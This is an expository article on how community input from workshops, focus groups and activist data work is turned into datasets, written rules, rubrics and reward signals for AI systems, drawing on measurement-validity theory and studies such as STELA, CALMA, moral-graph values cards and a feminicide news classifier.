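# Turning community input into datasets, written rules and reward signals for AI

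## What communities give and what model builders need

Companies and researchers who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes use workshops, interviews and public votes to ask the people affected by those systems how the systems should behave. Community input is what people say, write, vote for or judge in response. Before this input can have any effect, someone has to rewrite it into a form that can train, instruct or test a model, the trained program at the core of an AI system. This rewriting is called translation, and its product, such as a collection of examples or a page of rules, is called an artefact.

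Most of this work concerns large language models, the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train such a model on a vast body of text, then train it further to make its answers useful and acceptable. Community input usually enters during this later training or in tests of the finished model. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a survey from Stanford University, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that this is too late and that developers should attend to human concerns at every stage.

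### Why anyone has to translate

People describe good behaviour through stories, reasons, conditions and disagreements with one another. Training needs examples, rules, comparisons or numbers.

Ziems and colleagues describe a case that shows the gap between what communities give and what model builders need. Jörke and colleagues (2025) built GPTCoach, a fitness coach that runs on a language model. They first interviewed prospective users and health experts, and the experts spoke of staying "in the passenger seat": they help clients find their own goals and hold back advice that nobody requested. A training procedure can't use that metaphor directly, so the team gave the coach a counselling style called motivational interviewing, which draws out a person's own reasons for change. They then hired experts to label every transcript from a laboratory study. The coach's conversational moves were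 consistent with that style, or neutral, more than 93% of the time. That figure combines neutral moves with good ones, and the qualitative feedback still showed gaps between the coach and skilled human practitioners.

*Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) reports a workshop in which researchers from the social sciences and humanities wanted a model that would help them work carefully with vulnerable groups. One participant used a metaphor about herding goats to turn that goal into concrete user actions, and later sketched an interface that would show the model's own standpoint. The organisers deliberately separated imagination from technical feasibility, because people otherwise tend to fall back on suggesting better prompts and system fixes. Builders' needs can therefore narrow the input before anyone writes it down.

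A participant in a workshop for domestic-abuse survivors might say, "Don't just tell me to leave. First ask whether it is safe for me to be reading this." This invented remark contains a prohibition (do not offer "leave" as the whole answer), a required question (is it safe to read this?), an order (the question comes before any advice) and an implied reason (an abuser may be watching the screen). Without the word "just", the remark would rule out advice to leave altogether.

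*Editorial Alignment* (2026), which deals with institutions that publish knowledge for the public, says that a statement of what a model should do must describe the institution's values accurately and be something engineers can implement. A statement can easily meet one requirement but not the other.

### The four artefacts

A dataset is a collection of examples, such as users' questions paired with the answers a model ought to give. Training on it adjusts the model's internal numbers so that similar answers become more likely. The builder can instead keep the examples out of training and use them to test the model.

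A specification is a written document that sets out how a model should behave. It affects the model only if the builder gives it to the model as instructions or uses it to produce and select training material. In January 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a new constitution, which is a specification made of natural-language principles that developers train a model to follow. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that its uses in training include synthetic data (examples that a model generates) and the ranking of responses. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always match the document. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a similar document called the Model Spec, and Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, presented tests of how well models follow it. OpenAI wants its models to obey a chain of command that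 includes the Model Spec along with instructions from the company, outside developers and users, so a community's rule may conflict with other instructions even after a company accepts it.

A preference label records that someone judged one response better than another. A builder uses many such labels to train a reward model, which can score any response and tends to give higher scores to the kind of response that labellers preferred. The builder then trains the language model to produce responses with higher scores.

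A rubric is a list of criteria, sometimes weighted, for scoring a response or an image. A person can apply it, or an AI model, called a model judge, can do so faster. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) drew on workshops with three communities to write rubrics. Using a rubric to test a model doesn't change the model, though the result may influence whether anyone releases it. If the builder uses the scores in training, they become a reward signal, which is the number the model is trained to increase.

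The choice among these forms partly determines how much of a community's input is kept. A story can go into a dataset almost unchanged, but a single example doesn't show which of its details mattered. A specification can include people's reasons, while a bare preference label records only which response they preferred. Disagreement is hard to represent in all four forms. A majority vote among labellers removes it, and a specification that keeps both sides may not give the model a usable instruction.

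### Define, build, apply

Political scientists faced a similar problem long before AI developers did. Nobody can put a country on a scale and read off how democratic it is, yet scholars score countries for democracy all the time. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, offered a framework for such work, meant for qualitative and quantitative researchers alike, and insisted on separating disputes about a concept from problems in measuring it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, adapted it to AI systems that generate text or images. Three steps lead from a vague idea to a number:

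1. Define the concept. Researchers start from everything people might mean by a word and narrow it to a systematised concept, an explicit definition that connects the idea to things one can observe.
2. Build the instrument. This is operationalisation: the definition becomes labelling guidelines, a scoring rule, or a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories).
3. Apply the instrument to a sample of cases, which yields labels or scores.

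Wallach and colleagues work through the example of text that demeans social groups. Researchers might define it by choosing particular groups (women, people over 40, people with disabilities) and listing linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The measure is the total number of times these patterns occur in an output. To build the instrument, researchers must decide who does the counting. Sociolinguists know the patterns, members of the groups know the experience, and crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) cost least but may need more training. The counters will need guidelines with examples and counterexamples. To apply the instrument, researchers must decide which outputs to sample and from what population. Wallach and colleagues add a fourth activity, interrogation, in which people question whether the resulting numbers are valid. They also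 expect practical limits such as cost to make researchers revisit the definition.

Errors can enter at any of these transitions. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) treats validity problems as mismatches between levels, for example when a labelling procedure misses a dimension that the definition includes.

Communities benefit most from the separation of the first two steps, because someone with no technical training can object to a definition but will struggle to object to a scoring program, even one that rests on the same choice. Wallach and colleagues observe that machine learning practitioners often seem to jump straight from the vague idea to the instrument. Their examples include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping in language models. Both offer only a high-level definition of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers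 had to rely on their own ideas, which may contradict one another on questions such as whether a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype.

Wallach and colleagues wrote about evaluation, but the steps also apply to training. A reward model is an instrument that is meant to measure how good a response is, and a specification is the nearest thing many developers have to a systematised concept. Errors matter more in training, because a faulty score changes the model as well as misdescribing it.

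### How a bad measure escapes notice

A construct is an abstract idea that researchers cannot observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which measurements of a construct are meaningful and useful. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes it as always a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property. The hardest constructs to measure are contested ones, which people understand in several ways that depend on context and sometimes conflict.

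Jacobs and Wallach's main example is fairness. COMPAS, a tool used in the US justice system, scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Angwin and colleagues showed that it wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Later papers proved that a tool like COMPAS cannot meet both standards when the groups' underlying rates of reoffending differ. Much of the argument was mathematical. Jacobs and Wallach contend that the underlying disagreement was about which idea of fairness to uphold, and that the mathematics hid this choice from the people it was most likely to affect.

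Errors in measuring a less contested idea, such as healthcare need, can be just as hard to notice. Some US healthcare programmes select patients for extra support by predicted cost of care, assuming that cost reflects need. But Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different past costs because their access to care differed. Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients selected by one such system were Black. The problem is easy to miss because the scores look plausible, and accurate cost predictions can still be poor measures of need. Comparison with a similar tool may not reveal the problem either, since Jacobs and Wallach warn that tools relying on the same flawed proxy will tend to agree with one another.

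More data will not necessarily expose the problem. Suppose someone measures a person's height repeatedly. Each measurement is the true height plus an error,

ĥₙ = h + εₙ,

and if the errors average zero, the mean of many measurements approaches h. If the errors lean one way, the mean settles on the wrong number. Heights on dating websites behave like this, since both men and women overstate them, men more often and by more. The same reasoning applies to community input. If a builder asks labellers which response is "more polite" when a community had asked for respect, ten thousand further labels will give a more precise estimate of politeness.

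Jacobs and Wallach therefore divide construct validity into seven aspects. The examples below come from Wallach and colleagues and concern demeaning text.

| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the definition and the scores look reasonable? | A colleague points out that the patterns omit common slurs. |
| Content validity | Does the definition cover the idea, and does the instrument follow the definition? | Group members note a missing pattern: calling people with disabilities "inspirational". |
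| Convergent validity | Do the scores agree with other, already validated measures of the concept? | Researchers compare human counts with those of a classifier for the same patterns. |
| Discriminant validity | Do the scores differ from measures of other concepts? | Researchers check that they are not merely detecting hostile text. |
| Predictive validity | Do the scores predict related facts outside the definition? | High scores should help predict which prompts mention the groups. |
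| Hypothesis validity | Do the scores support what researchers already know? | Demeaning text should turn out to be a common source of complaints. |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the scores? | A filter suppresses text that group members wanted help writing about their own lives. |

Affected people can contribute most directly to the questions about content and consequences. Several of the other questions assume that a trustworthy measure already exists, but there often won't be one for a community's own idea of good behaviour.

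### From participatory design to design justice

The wish to involve affected people in technical work long predates language models. In Scandinavia, trade unionists and software developers such as Kristen Nygaard created participatory design, in which a technology's future users help design it. Costanza-Chock (2020), in *Design Justice*, follows other scholars in tracing it to the Norwegian Industrial Democracy Project of the 1960s, which brought choices about technology into collective bargaining. Unions had good reason to want this, since employers often used new machines to cut jobs or make them less skilled. An early success was UTOPIA, in which the Nordic Graphic Workers Union, researchers and technologists developed a page-layout application with newspaper typographers.

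Costanza-Chock writes that participatory design in the United States often lost its concern with workplace democracy, and at worst became a way of collecting product ideas. Even well-meaning designers usually keep the power to convene the process, choose who takes part and make the key decisions. Costanza-Chock argues that the people most affected should lead the design process, and that communities should own both the process and its results rather than only being heard. The Design Justice Network, whose organisers shaped the ideas in Costanza-Chock's book, commits itself to centring the voices of people "directly impacted by the outcomes of the design process", but that wording alone would still allow someone else to make the decisions.

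Costanza-Chock also gives a practical reason, building on the work of the management scholar Eric von Hippel. Explaining a need to a manufacturer takes time and effort, and generally more when the designers' lives differ greatly from the user's. By this argument, translation takes the most work for the communities whose input developers are least able to guess.

### Loss of meaning and loss of authority

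Turning community input into a dataset, written rules or a reward signal can fail in two ways. The result may express something different from what people meant (loss of meaning), or someone else may decide what it will express (loss of authority).

A community can keep its authority over a rule while its meaning is lost, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose a group of wheelchair users wants a travel assistant to mention any steps on a route before it mentions the distance. The group runs the project and approves its own rule, "put accessibility first", but the resulting model opens every answer with a general notice about accessibility and never mentions steps. The group had authority over the rule, but the model didn't do what the group meant. Now suppose instead that a company engineer writes "list any steps before the distance", and the model does so reliably. This preserves the group's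 meaning, but the company alone chose this request from among many, and it can delete the rule without asking anyone.

Authority is a particular concern in the published research. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) reviews earlier efforts to widen participation and concludes that people supply input but have no power over the final configuration of the models. Paid labelling has the same structure. Ziems and colleagues note that labellers make the judgments, but project managers or clients often choose which values take priority. Such an arrangement can produce a faithful dataset, but that depends on the skill and goodwill of people who do not answer to the community.

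Loss of meaning and loss of authority need different remedies. Anyone can check for a loss of meaning by comparing the artefact with what participants meant. Restoring authority instead requires rules about who may approve, change or reject the artefact. Authority also makes errors of meaning easier to repair. *Editorial Alignment* points out that when participants help design the system as well as supply data, they can examine, contest and revise that data.

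## From workshop talk and stories to themes, norms and values

Engineers usually see community input only after it has been heavily condensed. Hours of workshop talk may become a ten-word rule. Analysts normally condense the material through qualitative coding, in which they tag passages of talk or text with short labels, called codes, and group the codes into themes. Researchers often call this thematic analysis. Social scientists developed it to understand people, so anyone who wants to use it to instruct a model must also turn the themes into norms, which are short statements of what the model should do.

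### Recording, transcript, code, theme, norm

The reduction starts with the recording. The organisers of a workshop choose the questions, the people in the room and what the microphone picks up, so a remark made in the corridor afterwards never enters the data. Transcribers can mark pauses, laughter and interruptions, but many transcripts leave them out, so a sarcastic "that's really helpful" looks like praise. Transcribers may also remove names to protect participants, which can hide whether five complaints came from five people or one.

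Coding instructions in *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues, 2026) show the next two steps. The coders worked on written answers from a survey of PhD students in Europe. A sample answer asks for lower tuition fees and more scholarships, "especially for students from low-income backgrounds". The suggested codes are "reduced tuition fees", "increased scholarships" and "financial support for low-income students", and the suggested theme is "Financial Accessibility". The codes keep all three requests but lose the word "especially", so the group the writer singled out becomes one item in a list. The theme names only a topic, so two people who disagree about whether fees should fall can both count towards it.

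The coder makes choices at both steps. Bergmann and colleagues told coders to reuse existing codes before creating new ones, which keeps the list short but tends to fit unusual answers into codes based on what earlier respondents mentioned. They also asked for themes that were neither too specific nor too broad, because the themes would be counted and interpreted in a position paper. A different purpose could have justified different themes from the same answers.

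An analyst might code the invented remark from the domestic-abuse workshop, "Don't just tell me to leave. First ask whether it is safe for me to be reading this," as "safety and autonomy". The theme fits, but it leaves out what the chatbot should ask, that it should ask this first, and that someone else may be watching the screen. A model builder who saw only the theme might have the chatbot open with a helpline number, which could put the speaker in danger.

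A norm needs a direction, a strength and a scope, but a theme often has none of these. The analyst can go back to the transcript to find them or choose them using personal judgment. Readers of the finished norm can't tell which happened unless the analyst kept the quotations.

### Writing rules from focus groups

Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind did keep the quotations. For *STELA*, they held focus groups with 44 people from four historically marginalised communities in the United States: 12 women, 9 Latina/o/x participants, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians. Each community had two 90-minute online sessions.

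Participants reacted to sample conversations between a user and a chatbot. The researchers first asked experts in online hate speech to list themes of toxic language about each community. A language model then generated hundreds of conversations per theme, and the researchers chose 6 to 10 for each session, looking for ambiguous cases and sometimes shortening or rewording them. In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a PhD at Berkeley. The chatbot first says the user is probably eligible, but after learning that the user has worked as a software engineer for five years, it replies that the user is "no longer considered underprivileged". One participant wanted the chatbot to admit that it couldn't judge and to refer the user to someone who could.

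Before the session, participants rated each response on a seven-point scale from "not appropriate" to "fully appropriate" and explained their rating. They then discussed the samples with a professional moderator, without being asked to reach a consensus, and rated them again. In each community's first session, the moderator also asked which themes were missing, and the researchers used the answers to help choose samples for the second.

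Two of the researchers took notes and independently sorted participants' statements into four kinds: comments that a response was appropriate, comments that it was inappropriate, suggestions for a better response, and remarks about the session itself. They wrote provisional rules from the complaints and suggestions, so praise for a response did not lead directly to a rule. When a participant said that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", the rule became "Chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user." They kept a rule even if only one of them had found it.

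The researchers then merged similar rules from different sessions, which changed their meaning further. The Latina/o/x rule was against assumptions about users and their preferences, the women's rule was against "too many assumptions", and the Southeast Asian rule concerned only the user's preferences. Under the merged rule, the chatbot must not assume "any qualities about the user" unless explicitly stated. This is broader than the Southeast Asian version and stricter than the women's version, which tolerated some assumptions. The exception for explicitly stated qualities appears in none of the three original rules, although participants had made it in discussion.

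The process ended with 38 rules. Four outside experts compared the rules for the community they specialised in with participants' original statements. This wasn't member checking, in which participants say whether an interpretation is what they meant. A further review covered legal standards, safety practice and human rights, but the researchers kept its feedback out of the published ruleset.

Bergman and colleagues compared their rules with three lists by AI developers: 57 rules for Anthropic's Claude, 23 for DeepMind's Sparrow and 11 for Meta's Llama 2. They sorted every rule into one or more of ten categories. The table gives each category's percentage share of each list's total.

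| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21.3 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Helpful | 19.1 | 4.9 | 16.7 | 6.7 |
| Humble | 12.8 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Considerate | 12.8 | 15.9 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Factual | 10.6 | 2.4 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| Honest | 10.6 | 15.9 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| Harmless | 10.6 | 30.5 | 37.5 | 73.3 |
| Formal | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Rights-respecting | 0.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 |
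| Deferential | 0.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The developers' lists concentrate on harmful content. Participants more often wanted fair treatment of different groups, sources for factual claims, and less certainty about complicated social questions. Human rights and existential risk, which appear in the Claude list, did not come up in the focus groups.

The 21.3% share for impartiality represents only ten rules, and the researchers' materials may have encouraged that emphasis, because the sample conversations dealt with stereotypes and contested social questions. The developers' lists also date from 2022 and 2023, and Anthropic has since published its new constitution.

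The transcripts contain reasons that the counts leave out. Developers and participants both wanted chatbots to be careful with advice, for example, but participants explained that a hasty answer about money could discourage someone from going to university. Several also said that a chatbot should never sacrifice truth for politeness. Some rules came from a single community, such as the Latina/o/x participants' request that a chatbot avoid the term "illegal aliens".

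Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that participants neither proposed the rules nor controlled the results. They also leave open whether a model that follows these rules would do less harm than one that follows a developer's list.

### Letting participants do the coding

STELA's participants judged conversations that researchers had picked, and researchers wrote the rules. In *CALMA*, Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tried to reduce the researchers' influence by having participants produce the dimensions of judgment, or "axes". Most developers choose these dimensions themselves. *Desired behaviors*, a study of ethics in machine learning, traces the widely used trio "helpful, honest, and harmless" to Askell and colleagues, who chose it partly because the words are "simple and memorable". OpenAI and DeepMind then adopted it with small changes.

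CALMA has four steps:

1. Familiarise. Participants learn how the model will be used and how to code text. The training examples come from an unrelated subject, so that they don't suggest answers.
2. Interact. Participants talk with the model about whatever they like within its intended use.
3. Reflect. They label the values they see in their own conversations and in a small shared set, then group related labels.
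4. Discuss. The group compares labels, agrees on definitions and ranks the most relevant axes.

The pilot used a chatbot meant to help high-school students with history. One group had 11 students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), all US citizens, and the other had 15 professionals from India. Six of the MIT students and 12 of the professionals took part in the discussions.

Labels varied widely even within a group. The MIT students all coded the same short answer about Thanksgiving, and their labels included "factual", "dry", "incomplete", "racially biased" and "American viewpoint". Averaging the labels would have hidden that some students saw a plain summary and others saw a one-sided account of colonisation.

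The MIT group finished with six axes: cultural context, source, empathy, comprehension level, geographic breadth and confidence level. The Indian group finished with eleven, some of which, such as emotion and complexity, were close to the MIT axes. Others had no MIT counterpart, including whether the chatbot tells users how to think, which school of historical thought it follows, and whether it detects a false premise in a question.

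Both groups also used the label "bias", but the Indian participants mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the MIT students focused on race and cultural framing. An analyst who pooled the labels would have missed this difference. Soni and colleagues therefore recommend that participants define their labels in discussion and attach examples.

Researchers still influenced the result. Early participants produced labels such as "summary" and "introduction", and labels about values appeared only after the team changed the training. The researchers also arranged the labels by similarity on the map that participants used in the discussion. The Indian group lost time to technical problems, and its members disagreed about whether they had reached a consensus. Neither group was representative, and men outnumbered women in both. The pilot shows that participants can produce usable axes, but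 it didn't test whether training on them improves a model.

### Turning a personal story into a value

While axes describe qualities of a response, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) starts with the choices people make in their own lives. It uses the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the intimacy matters to the person beyond the choice itself, so only intimacy counts as a value.

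In their trial, each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. The questions were about a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do homework, and the weapons that the rioters of 6 January used. A second chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, then interviewed the participant about what a good answer should take into account.

People often reply to such questions with a slogan or a rule. The interviewer then asked what good thing the rule protects, when the participant had lived by it, or what someone they admired would pay attention to. GPT-4 used the answers to write a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to when choosing. Participants could edit the card until they were satisfied. In the trial, 97% of participants arrived at a card, including people who began with a slogan such as "Abortion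 is murder".

A card gives a model much more detailed guidance than a word like "tradition". In one illustration, "follow the word of the religious leader" becomes a question about whether the chatbot can help the girl find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. This changes more than the wording, because a believer may have meant that the leader's word should settle the matter, and the card omits that claim. Klingefjord and colleagues regard the change as an advantage because they think many conflicts over values are really conflicts between slogans. Someone who cares most about their moral verdict could reasonably object that the interview has replaced it with something milder.

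The researchers link the cards in a moral graph to show which value should guide a response. For a particular context, such as advising someone in distress, an arrow runs from card B to card A if most voters consider A wiser. A counts as wiser if a person who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B in that context, because A makes clear what was important about B or balances B with other concerns.

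To collect the votes, GPT-4 wrote short stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three and said whether the character had become wiser. The researchers ranked the cards with PageRank, an algorithm originally designed for web pages, which passes support along the arrows. If some people judge A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A,

B → A → D,

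then D benefits from the first vote too. A simple count of votes for each card would lose that connection.

The trial involved 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, who typically took 15 minutes. It produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. Most participants (89.1%) felt well represented. The researchers also showed people their own card beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% agreed that their card's position was fair. The paper's abstract describes this as agreement that the whole graph was fair, but the question covered only the participant's own card and the two shown with it. Participants also rated the process above two comparison exercises based on Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which Anthropic edited public statements into a constitution.

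Klingefjord and colleagues hoped that the graph would rank the values of people with relevant experience highly without anyone naming experts in advance. They found 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in those conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more votes came in, but fell slightly in a simple count. This is encouraging but covers only one value on one question.

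The main weakness is the heavy reliance on GPT-4, which interviews people, writes the cards and composes stories that present each change as a plausible gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway the vote. About 4% of the time, they could not reconcile two values and left the comparison out. The ratings also cover only the graph, since nobody had yet used it to train a model that participants could judge.

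### When a language model writes the summary

Using a chatbot to interview people saves labour, as does using a model to summarise or code what thousands of people have written. But the model's output may omit minority views or show agreement that doesn't exist.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured the loss of minority views. Its researchers collected 3,000 opinions from people in the United States on ten public questions and had 18 models summarise them. A separate group of 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and rated a summary, partly on how well it represented their opinion. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score all the summaries from 0 to 1.

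For the minority test, the researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model represented the self-described minority less well. The gap reached 0.08 on tariff policy and was about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. When they used a program to find opinions with unusual content, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Groups chosen at random differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

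The people who felt they were in a minority and the people with unusual opinions overlapped by less than 10%. One respondent welcomed tariffs for a rare reason, that they restart conversations about race, but didn't feel in the minority. Anyone who promises to protect minority views therefore has to decide whether that means rare views or the views of people who feel outnumbered.

The gaps are small but consistent. These averages can't show whether a particular view became slightly vaguer or disappeared, and its disappearance would matter far more to the person who held it. The judge is also imperfect. Its scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match, although the best general-purpose model reached only about 0.20.

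There is less evidence on invented agreement, which that experiment did not measure. The scoring instructions in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) include a suitable check of whether a summary avoids implying consensus when opinions are split. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) lists finding ways to represent diverse perspectives without "false consensus" as a research priority for the field.

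More recent models haven't closed the gap with human writers. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five document collections. When the researchers used freshly written human summaries, the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness to the source grew on every collection. None of this material came from public deliberation, so the evidence about workshop input is indirect.

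Studies of coding find a similar loss of detail, mostly in the themes. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), human analysts found nine themes in participants' comments on a virtual-reality training, while two versions of GPT-4o found six each. A third of the human themes appeared in neither model's analysis. The humans gave more weight to emotional distress and personal context, while the models gave more to systems and procedures. *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) also reports that a model produced fewer and larger themes than a human annotator.

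*Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026), a study in human–robot interaction, found that model-written codes tended to paraphrase what people had said. Human analysts identified power dynamics as a theme, but the model's analysis scattered it across several categories. Someone who read only the model's themes could miss that participants shared this concern, which matters particularly for groups whose complaint is about power.

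Other results are more favourable to the models. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), a software engineering study, evaluators who didn't know who had written each code, or label, preferred the model's 61% of the time. They found its codes concise and specific, though some misrepresented participants.

Bergmann and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with human coders on 903 answers from their PhD survey. They measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how often two coders make the same choice about whether to group a pair of answers together. A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means identical groupings. Average agreement was 0.61 for codes and 0.54 for themes, but only 0.35 and 0.31 on the question about students' finances.

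Bergmann and colleagues describe this as close to human consistency, which they report as 0.68. But that figure compares each person's codes with the same person's themes. Only one person coded each question, so the study can't show how much two people would have agreed.

### Human coders disagree too

Defenders of automated coding reply that human analysis isn't a fixed standard either. The best evidence comes from Consult, a UK government tool that sorts responses to public consultations into themes. Its first live test covered about 2,000 responses in Scotland, where officials checked and refined the themes before the tool sorted the responses into them. The UK government conceded at the time that this sorting is subjective and that people don't always agree.

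Consult later processed more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 for Consult, compared with 0.74 between human reviewers. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a coder misses themes the reference coder assigned or adds themes the reference coder did not.

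According to official figures from October 2025, reported in MLex's *UK govt AI tool accelerated decision to abolish water regulator* (2025), the AI tool Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. These percentages aren't comparable, because the tool had two chances to match and each human group had one. A tool that copied one group would score 100%, even if that group was wrong.

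The reply is still reasonable, because if two careful teams disagree this often, a difference between a model and one human coder doesn't prove that the model is wrong. But disagreement between people can also be useful. STELA's two researchers compared their notes and kept rules that only one of them had found. A single automated coding doesn't include this comparison unless someone arranges it.

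High average agreement can also hide the loss of a rare request. Suppose that five out of 1,000 people ask for a chatbot to check whether it is safe to talk, and a tool files all five under general safety advice. The tool could still agree with a careful human on the other 995 responses. In Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?*, most people thought human oversight was crucial to using Consult safely, and they wanted more human checking on sensitive and local issues so that the tool would not miss critical information.

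## From lived experience to labelled datasets

Themes and norms describe good behaviour in general terms, while a labelled dataset gives each individual case a label, such as "relevant" or "not relevant". Anyone who builds one from people's experience has to decide what counts as one case, which labels to use, how to explain them, who applies them, and what to do with cases that fit none.

Activists who record feminicide have had to make all these choices. Catherine D'Ignazio, who studies data and power, defines feminicide as the murder of a woman or girl "for reasons relating to her gender". According to Northeastern University's *Counting Feminicide with Catherine D'Ignazio*, her definition covers killings by partners and relatives as well as organised crime, racialised violence and induced suicide. Official figures are often scant or contested, so activists in Latin America and elsewhere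 compile their own, mostly from news reports. They copy the details of each case into a spreadsheet or database, as Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues describe in *News as Data for Activists*.

### What counts as one example

An activist and geophysicist built Los Feminicidios en México, a database in which each record concerns one killing. *Data Justice Stories* (2022) lists some of its fields: the victim's age range, the location, the killer's relationship to the victim, the type of feminicide and whether the report has been verified. The fields limit what people can later learn from the data. For example, if a database has no column for earlier calls to the police, nobody can use it to show how often the police had a warning.

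The activists' database records cases, but a program that searches the news for feminicides is trained on articles, each labelled by whether it reports one. A death that ten newspapers covered can therefore produce ten rows in the training data, while a death that no newspaper covered produces none. The activists can also record a case as unverified, but whoever labels an article must choose yes or no.

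A third dataset, built in workshops from December 2024 onwards, records the quality of news reporting on feminicide. In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) asked activists, journalists and researchers to mark good and bad practices in articles, such as explaining the legal process or blaming the victim, and to give each article an overall rating from 1 to 7. An article that documents a killing well could therefore be a clear positive example for the search program but an example of terrible journalism in this dataset.

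### Training a program to find reports

Activists who monitor the news spend hours reading about violent deaths. The Data Against Feminicide project aimed to reduce that work with a classifier that picks out relevant articles. *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* (Suresh, Movva and colleagues, 2022) describes how activists and researchers designed the datasets and models together. They collected and labelled articles in repeated rounds, concentrating on cases the models handled badly and questioning who the word "feminicide" included or left out.

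Dogan (2022), in *Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection*, reports that the team interviewed ten activist groups across the Americas and then designed the tools with two of them. One partner supplied a sample search query and worked with the researchers to choose positive and negative examples from the results. Other interviewed groups contributed more articles. The team trained a logistic regression model, a simple statistical model, to estimate the probability of feminicide from an article's words.

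On 74 articles kept out of training, the model classified 81% correctly and found 93% of the relevant ones (its recall). These figures imply about 14 mistakes, at most about five of them missed reports, so most were false alarms. That balance suits someone who would rather read and discard an irrelevant article than overlook a death.

The classifier is one part of a longer process, which Bhargava and colleagues set out:

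1. Each activist group gives the system search terms, a region and a set of news sources.
2. The system collects matching stories every day, and the classifier scores each one.
3. It keeps stories that score above a threshold, which is 0.75 unless someone changes it.
4. It groups articles that seem to concern the same event, because activists found it exhausting to read about one death again and again.
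5. It emails the results to the group.

The default English and Spanish classifiers were each trained on only about 400 labelled articles. For Women Count USA, whose broad query matched roughly 15,000 stories a day in one news archive alone, the system forwarded 0.94% of the articles it collected. For Mumalá, a group in Argentina with a much narrower query, it forwarded 9%. These shares show how much reading the system removed, but not how many real cases it removed. The activists' own reports are encouraging on this point. Dawn Wilcox of Women Count USA wrote that she had found 38 cases in one week from sources she had never seen before.

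### The cases the first models missed

Seven groups tried the tools for eight weeks in spring 2021. Three in Latin America and one in the United States tracked all feminicides in their areas, while the other three US groups tracked killings of Black or Indigenous women. Each week, Dogan surveyed the groups on whether the tools had made finding and recording cases easier or less taxing, with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

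| What the groups tracked | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Missing and murdered Indigenous women and girls | 2.55 |
| Deaths of Black women involving police officers | 2.75 |
| Feminicides of Black women | 2.83 |
| All feminicides in an area (four groups) | 3.86 |

Each of the three lower averages comes from a single group, so the differences among them mean little. The gap between them and the last row matters more, and it matches what the groups reported. Groups tracking killings of Black or Indigenous women sometimes received no relevant articles, or so many irrelevant ones that the alerts wasted their time. The overall scores from the test on 74 articles did not reveal this problem.

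Dogan considers several causes. The English training articles may have included too few deaths of Black and Indigenous women, or the general search query may have failed to find such articles. Journalists also write differently about these victims, and often don't write about them at all. More labelled examples could help with the shortage of training articles, but they can't recover a death that no outlet reported.

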